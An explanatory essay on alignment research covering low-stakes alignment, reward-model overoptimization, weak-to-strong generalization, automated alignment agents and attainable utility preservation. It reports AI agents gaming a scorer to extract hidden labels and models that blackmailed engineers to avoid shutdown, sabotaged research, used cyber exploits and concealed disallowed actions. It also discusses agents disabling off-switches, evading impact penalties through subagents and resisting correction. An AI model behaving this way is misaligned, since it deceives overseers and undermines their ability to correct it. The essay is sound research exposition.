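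The assumption removes the problem of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. A system may behave badly in unfamiliar situations, but it does little damage before developers can retrain it on them. Developers don't have to foresee the dangerous cases, and a limit on average harm is enough.

Christiano argues that if the overseer could also score every decision correctly, ordinary reinforcement learning would come close to the formal goal. The √T comes from a theorem about training with a convex loss. Neural networks don't have a convex loss, so he has only an informal argument for them. He expects a failure to find the best network to hurt aligned and misaligned systems alike, so he compares the system with the best one that training can find. One reader objected that the fair comparison is with whatever people would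 use instead of the AI, which might be better.

Scoring the decisions is still hard. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do enormous harm there if people didn't understand the steps. If each step looked good to the overseer, retraining would only encourage the system to continue.

Low-stakes alignment is a relaxation in the optimizer's sense, at least for a problem with only two outcomes, pass and fail. It assumes the worst events can't happen and leaves the designer every option, so a method that works when mistakes can be disastrous still works under this assumption. This holds only if the assumption is about the world and not about the AI. If a training method creates a risk of disaster, for example by producing a system that can tamper with its own scores, the designer can't use the assumption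 to dismiss that risk. Christiano concedes that his definition doesn't completely exclude this, because the losses in the formula depend partly on how the designer trains the system.

Christiano isolates this subproblem for several reasons. It is precise enough that researchers can judge a proposed solution, and a researcher who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the full problem anyway. A solution would probably also help with disasters. Adversarial training needs a specification of bad behavior to search for, and a good way of scoring decisions might provide one. Christiano thinks scoring decisions well requires finding out what the system knows, which would also help expose a system that is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

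Another reader pointed out that some of the difficulty of unfamiliar situations has moved from the AI to the overseer. The AI no longer has to handle these situations correctly the first time, but the overseer has to judge them correctly whenever they come up.

### A reward model in place of the truth

To measure how far an imperfect overseer falls short of a perfect one, an experimenter needs to know the right answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model as the truth. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then chose replies that the proxy scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

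The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. The drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the drift, Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, two values chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

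| Number of replies (n) | Drift | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it up to n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. They think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

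Reinforcement learning gave the same rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. In these experiments, a penalty on drift raised the proxy's score for a given amount of drift but left the true reward unchanged, so it acted like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Fresh comparisons should help more. Suppose the developer divides d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same, the true reward rises by β × d × log k. With the values above and d at 10, four rounds would raise the true reward from 4.2 to 7.7. Low stakes allow this kind of repeated correction, although the formula must break down if the rounds become too short.

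The gold model is a perfect overseer only by definition. Human labelers sometimes choose a reply that only appears to do what they want, and the experiment leaves out this second source of error. Its language models were also not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### What correct comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They prove that, whatever the training method, the gain in true reward is at most

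σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on drift, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 1% and the developer has 300,000 comparisons. If drift isn't the limiting factor, the gain is at most 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this by only 12%, and doubling it would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

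This bound applies even if the judge gets every comparison right, because the judge answers only a limited number of questions. The formula also suggests a limit on drift of log(1 + 2pM), which is about 8.7 in the example. A lower limit wastes some of the data, while a higher one risks optimizing the proxy's errors.

The proof makes the big simplifying assumption that the true rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The pattern held when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing replies rather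 than training a language model against the proxies, and no people took part.

### Performance gap recovered

Future overseers may have to judge systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the human overseer:

1. They trained a weak model on correct labels and measured its performance.
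2. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its performance is called the *ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (ceiling − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that only matches the weak model scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 100%.

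Integer programmers use the same arithmetic to judge cutting planes. In the 33-city traveling-salesman example, the first bound was 33 and the shortest tour was 42. Raising the bound to 40 closes 7/9 of the gap, or 78%.

| | Start | Reached | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed | First bound | Better bound | True optimum |
| Performance gap recovered | Weak model | Trained student | Another trained model |

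A valid cut never removes the optimum, so the first share can't exceed 100%, but the second can because its ceiling is only what one training method achieved with correct labels.

Burns and colleagues ran into this when they trained models to predict which replies ChatGPT users would prefer. An extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, improved both the student and the model trained on correct labels, so they raised the ceiling before recalculating the PGR. Suppose such a step in the example above lifts the student from 72% to 75% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%. The PGR is 62.5% against the new ceiling, but would be 75% against the old one. In the real experiment, the PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points after the correction.

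### How much weak supervision recovers

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On ChatGPT preferences, the task closest to real alignment training, they usually recovered about 10%.

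The strong student models can do better than their weak labels because they have already learned much of what they need from ordinary text. The labels only have to indicate which task to perform. In one test, a simple classifier using the strong model's activations was right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. The same kind of classifier reached 78% after the strong model had trained on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's activations.

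Too much of this training makes the student worse. A student that fits the weak labels perfectly copies every mistake in them, so its PGR is zero. Where the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on ChatGPT preferences rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, much as the true reward did in the gold-model experiments. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective.

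Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, but it didn't help everywhere.

They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's. The students' training data also included a lot of human text related to the tasks, while no such text exists for abilities beyond human level.

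### Searching for better methods

The strongest result so far came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 97% on predicting which chat replies people prefer. Their work took five days and cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The weak and strong models in the experiment were both small, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters.

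The result carried over only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematical answers and 47% on checking code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had reached 78% on the small models and tried it in the production training of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between replies.

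The students never trained on correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that had them. The search therefore relied on a perfect overseer, which nobody will have for tasks that people can't judge. Some agents exploited the scorer by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and some ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of the tricks.

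Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a firmer ceiling, a perfect benchmark score. Their agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the new training closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. A model that goes from 50% to 91% closes 82% of the gap. No model can score above 100%, so a perfect score is a true limit, just as the optimal length is for a tour.

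The researchers combined benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. Shares of 90% and 40% average 60%, while 90% and 0% average zero. The best methods covered from 26% of the distance for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

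A perfect benchmark score does not guarantee perfect behavior. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because existing tests can measure them. They distinguish this work from *scalable oversight*, which tries to help people supervise tasks they can't easily judge, for example through debate.

### When training meets a new situation

Real developers can correct a system only on the cases they think of, and must hope the correction carries over to other cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had put AI agents in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to write thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on transcripts in which the AI resists the temptation.

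The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | about 1% |
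| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last two rows are equally good on these tests, but training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model that learned to give ethical advice did better on an older version of those audits, although its training was less like the tests and used about 1/28 as much text.

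Another language model had checked that the AI resisted temptation in every dilemma, so faulty labels don't explain the difference. The overseer was right about these cases, but the cases covered too few of the situations the model would later encounter. This is the distribution shift that Christiano's assumption removes. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative, since a low score may show only that the model has learned to handle that kind of scene.

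The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than examples alone, and that combining the two works best.

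Despite these gains, Lindsey (December 2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. The team now looks for the root causes of such behavior and studies how models generalize.

Oversight may also get worse as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss more of how it reached its answer, so the team is also working on ways to monitor its internal activations.

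## Testing the procedure on one proposal: attainable utility preservation

A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly may break furniture on the way, and its designers can't list everything it should leave alone. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is Alex Turner's method for reducing such side effects without a list. Turner credits the idea to relaxation, so we can apply the optimizer's procedure to it and ask what he dropped, whether the easier problem gave a bound, how he restored what he had dropped, and how much the result lost.

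### Supposing that we know what people want

In early 2018 Turner had convinced himself that no clean measure of side effects was possible. Even with a complete list of an AI's effects on the world, someone must decide which ones are its fault. An AI that is penalized for every broken vase has a reason to stop people from breaking their own, but if it is penalized only for the breakages that count as its fault, it has a reason to make people break vases for it.

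*Problem relaxation as a tactic* describes how Turner got unstuck at a whiteboard. He first imagined infinite computing power, then a perfect model of the world, and was still confused. Then he imagined a complete utility function for human preferences, and the answer was "almost trivially obvious." An AI does harm when it lowers the utility that is still attainable. If the best attainable score falls from 10 to 7, the harm is 3, regardless of how much of the world has changed. According to a footnote, this account is tidier than the real events, and Turner needed a month or two to understand his own idea.

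Only the third assumption, that the designer has the full utility function, removed the difficulty. It gives a true relaxation, since the designer can ignore the extra knowledge, but the bound is useless because it is the same for every proposal. The designer could just have the AI maximize the full utility function, so the best relaxed result is always an AI with no unwanted side effects. Turner's first post on AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), points out that nobody would then worry about impact. The assumption did give Turner a definition of harm.

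### Restoring the missing knowledge

Nobody has that utility function, so Turner proposed penalizing changes in the AI's ability to achieve many different goals. This replaced three parts of the relaxed answer at once:

| Relaxed answer | AUP |
|---|---|
| What people want | Many other goals, often random ones |
| How well people could achieve it | How well the AI could achieve them |
| Only losses count | Gains count too |

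According to the 2018 post, people's abilities are complicated to model, and using the AI's own abilities instead gave better behavior. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an AI that is about to be switched off could disable the switch, which would make it better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the reward for taking action a in situation s as

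R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) ÷ (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)).

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could earn for goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose a crate stands between a robot and its destination. The robot can shove the crate into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer route around it. The designer has picked three other goals.

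| | Do nothing | Shove the crate | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Attainable reward, goal 1 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Attainable reward, goal 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Attainable reward, goal 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total change | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Total change ÷ 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With λ at 0.67, shoving the crate scores 1 − 0.335 = 0.665 and going round scores 0.9 − 0.067 = 0.833, so the robot goes round. It shoves the crate if λ is below 0.25 and does nothing if λ is above 9.

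The penalty weight λ works like the price u in the budget problem, and it can also give a bound. If the scaled change may be at most 0.1, setting λ to 0.25 shows that no plan within that limit earns more than 0.9, the reward for going round. This bounds the task reward but not the harm to people.

Turner's early proofs also don't show that a small measured change means a small loss for people. The 2018 version gives the agent a budget, measured against a tiny action such as making one paperclip, and proves that the agent never chooses an action that exceeds it. The 2019 paper proves that the agent's estimates converge as it learns.

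That would follow if the true goal were on the list, at least for the agent's own ability to achieve it. The loss on any one goal can't exceed the total change, so going round could reduce that ability by at most 2. But a handful of random goals will almost never include the true one. On a very long list, the average change could be small even if the loss on one goal were large.

### Five small worlds

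Turner and colleagues tested AUP on small grids where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused a particular side effect. The standard setup used 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the grid.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP, one step ahead | AUP, planning ahead |
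|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The simpler version of AUP disables the switch because it compares acting now with waiting one step. Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on, and each step counts for 0.996 times the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. The planning version compares acting and then waiting with waiting throughout. If the agent waits throughout, it gets switched off and the goal is worth nothing, so the difference is large.

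Other design choices mattered just as much. An agent that compared the world with its starting state stopped the pallet. An agent that compared it with a world in which it had never acted put the vase back on the conveyor belt, because in that world the vase would have broken. An agent that was penalized only for losses disabled the switch.

Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough. They inferred that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some also protects others. The whole repair depends on this correlation, which they observed in a few tiny worlds but did not prove. In these grids, reaching the destination also ends the game and reduces every other attainable reward to zero, which the measure penalizes, so with λ above 1 the agent never finishes its task.

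### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a harder test in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns rewards for creating gray cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

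SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one a random reward and learn from it. The researchers instead trained the agent in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps it moved at random, and a network then learned to compress what it saw into a single number.
2. For about a million steps, a second network learned how high the agent could push that number. This was the only auxiliary goal.
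3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create gray cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
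| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The best possible score is zero, so AUP closed 72% of the distance to a perfect score on the first task but only about 25% on the last. The figures also depend on which levels the game generates. In separate runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings left just over half of the side effects and earned 98% of the reward. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the same levels they had used to train them.

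A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks. But it also reduced the reward, and the agent usually earned nothing when yellow cells appeared at random.

In SafeLife, AUP worked well with one goal but poorly with four or eight. This is puzzling because more goals helped in the small grids, and they should help if AUP works by covering many possible goals. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so any one of those goals can be enough to detect the damage, but they had no theory that predicted the result.

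### Ways around the penalty

AUP measures what the agent itself could do, and it never penalizes doing nothing. Stuart Armstrong shows in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can exploit this by building a second machine. If the machine leaves the agent's measured abilities unchanged, building it incurs no penalty, and the agent can then stand still while the machine acts without restriction. The designer has constrained only one of the two decision-makers. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted would restrain the machine somewhat, but that comparison made the agent put the vase back on the belt.

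The agent doesn't need a second machine, because it can restrict its own future actions. Suppose it is penalized for approaching a button, since being closer makes it better able to press the button. If it first locks its steering so that it can only go straight, it can walk past the button without being penalized. The penalty was meant to limit the agent's power to press the button, but it now limits only actually pressing it.

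Turner noted other weaknesses in *Attainable Utility Preservation*. When a robot damages nearby objects, the damage affects what it can do next. Harm on the other side of the world may not affect the agent's options, so he expected trouble with systems that don't act through a body. For a moving car, "doing nothing" can mean crashing, so the agent would incur a penalty at every step for steering safely. He thought a better choice of default behavior would fix that.

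### What an optimizer would have asked for

An operations researcher would have begun the restoring step by writing down the problem that the formula was meant to solve. Turner did this four years later, with Saxena and Tadepalli, in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). They define a game in which an assistant acts for a while without knowing the true goal, and then a person reveals it. They prove that the best strategy balances the average reward before then against the ability to achieve whatever goal the person reveals.

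Once a problem is written down, we can measure a gap. In the robot and crate example, we can assume that the owner later reveals a goal worth 2. There is a 1 in 4 chance that this goal requires moving the crate, which is impossible once the crate is in the corner.

| | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Shove the crate | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Go round | 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 |
| Bound with free knowledge of the later goal | 2.975 |

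The bound comes from a robot that knows the goal in advance and shoves the crate only when that does no harm. Going round is therefore within 0.075 of the optimum, while shoving the crate might be as much as 0.475 below it. Subtracting a penalty for the advance knowledge, as in the shop example, lowers the bound to 2.9 and proves that going round is optimal. AUP finds this plan when λ is between 0.25 and 9, but its formula doesn't depend on the 1 in 4 chance, so a designer can't tell from the formula alone which λ to use.

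Turner and colleagues apply a similar score to two of the small grids, adding the reward from the first ten steps to the best result still attainable under goals the agent never saw. But their game doesn't fully justify AUP, because it favors an agent that gains abilities, while AUP penalizes gains. They also warn that a real agent might protect its options by preventing people from correcting it.

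The optimizer would next ask for a proven limit on the loss from replacing the true goal with other goals. The 2020 paper gives a different limit. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the attainable reward for *any* goal differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount per step and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.97 and k at 10, this is 8.8 out of a possible 33.3. The limit holds for the true goal even if nobody knows what that goal is. It shows that reversible actions do limited damage, but it doesn't show that actions with a small AUP penalty are reversible.

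*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closer to a guarantee by making AUP one of five separate scores. Deference to people, a working off-switch, honesty and low impact all take priority over the task. In a single round, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the scoring error. If the constant is 0.4 and that sum is 0.1, the chance is at most 4%. A further theorem covers several rounds and agents that create other agents, the case that Armstrong exploited. However, the single-round result requires the scores to be nearly right in every possible history. It also counts measured impact as the failure, so it doesn't show how much people lose when the measured impact is small.

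Turner's relaxation therefore never gave a useful bound. It did serve as a starting point for a repair, much like a Lagrangian heuristic. The repair often reduces side effects in games, but it has no guaranteed limit on the loss. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment," meaning for systems at least as capable as people, and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He still admired the SafeLife result and thought he had correctly worked out what people mean by impact. A commenter who had also left the field agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion. The relaxation was most useful as guidance, since its definition of harm has held up better than the formula Turner built from it.
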